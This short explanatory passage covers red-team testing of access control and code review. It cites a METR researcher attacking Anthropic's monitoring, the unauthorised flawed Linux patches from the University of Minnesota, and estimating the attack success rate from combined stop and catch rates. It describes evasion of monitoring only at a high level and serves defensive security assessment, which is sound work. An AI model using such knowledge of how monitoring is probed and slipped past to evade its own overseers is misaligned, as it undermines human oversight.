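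To test access control, the owner hires a team to try to break in. Some members should start as outsiders, others with an ordinary employee's account and others with an administrator's, because each starting point tests different barriers. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in this way and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

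The team needs permission from someone with authority over the system. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, without permission, to see whether the volunteers would accept them. When the maintainers found out, they banned the university's contributions and spent time rechecking its earlier ones.

An owner with both measurements can combine them to estimate how often attacks succeed. If access control stops 80% of attempts and reviewers catch 75% of the changes that get through, about 5% of attempts should succeed. But this assumes that attackers who are good at getting in are no better than others at hiding what they do, which is doubtful. The owner can get a more reliable estimate by letting the team attempt the whole attack, from getting in to leaving a harmless change in the running system, and counting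 how often nobody notices.
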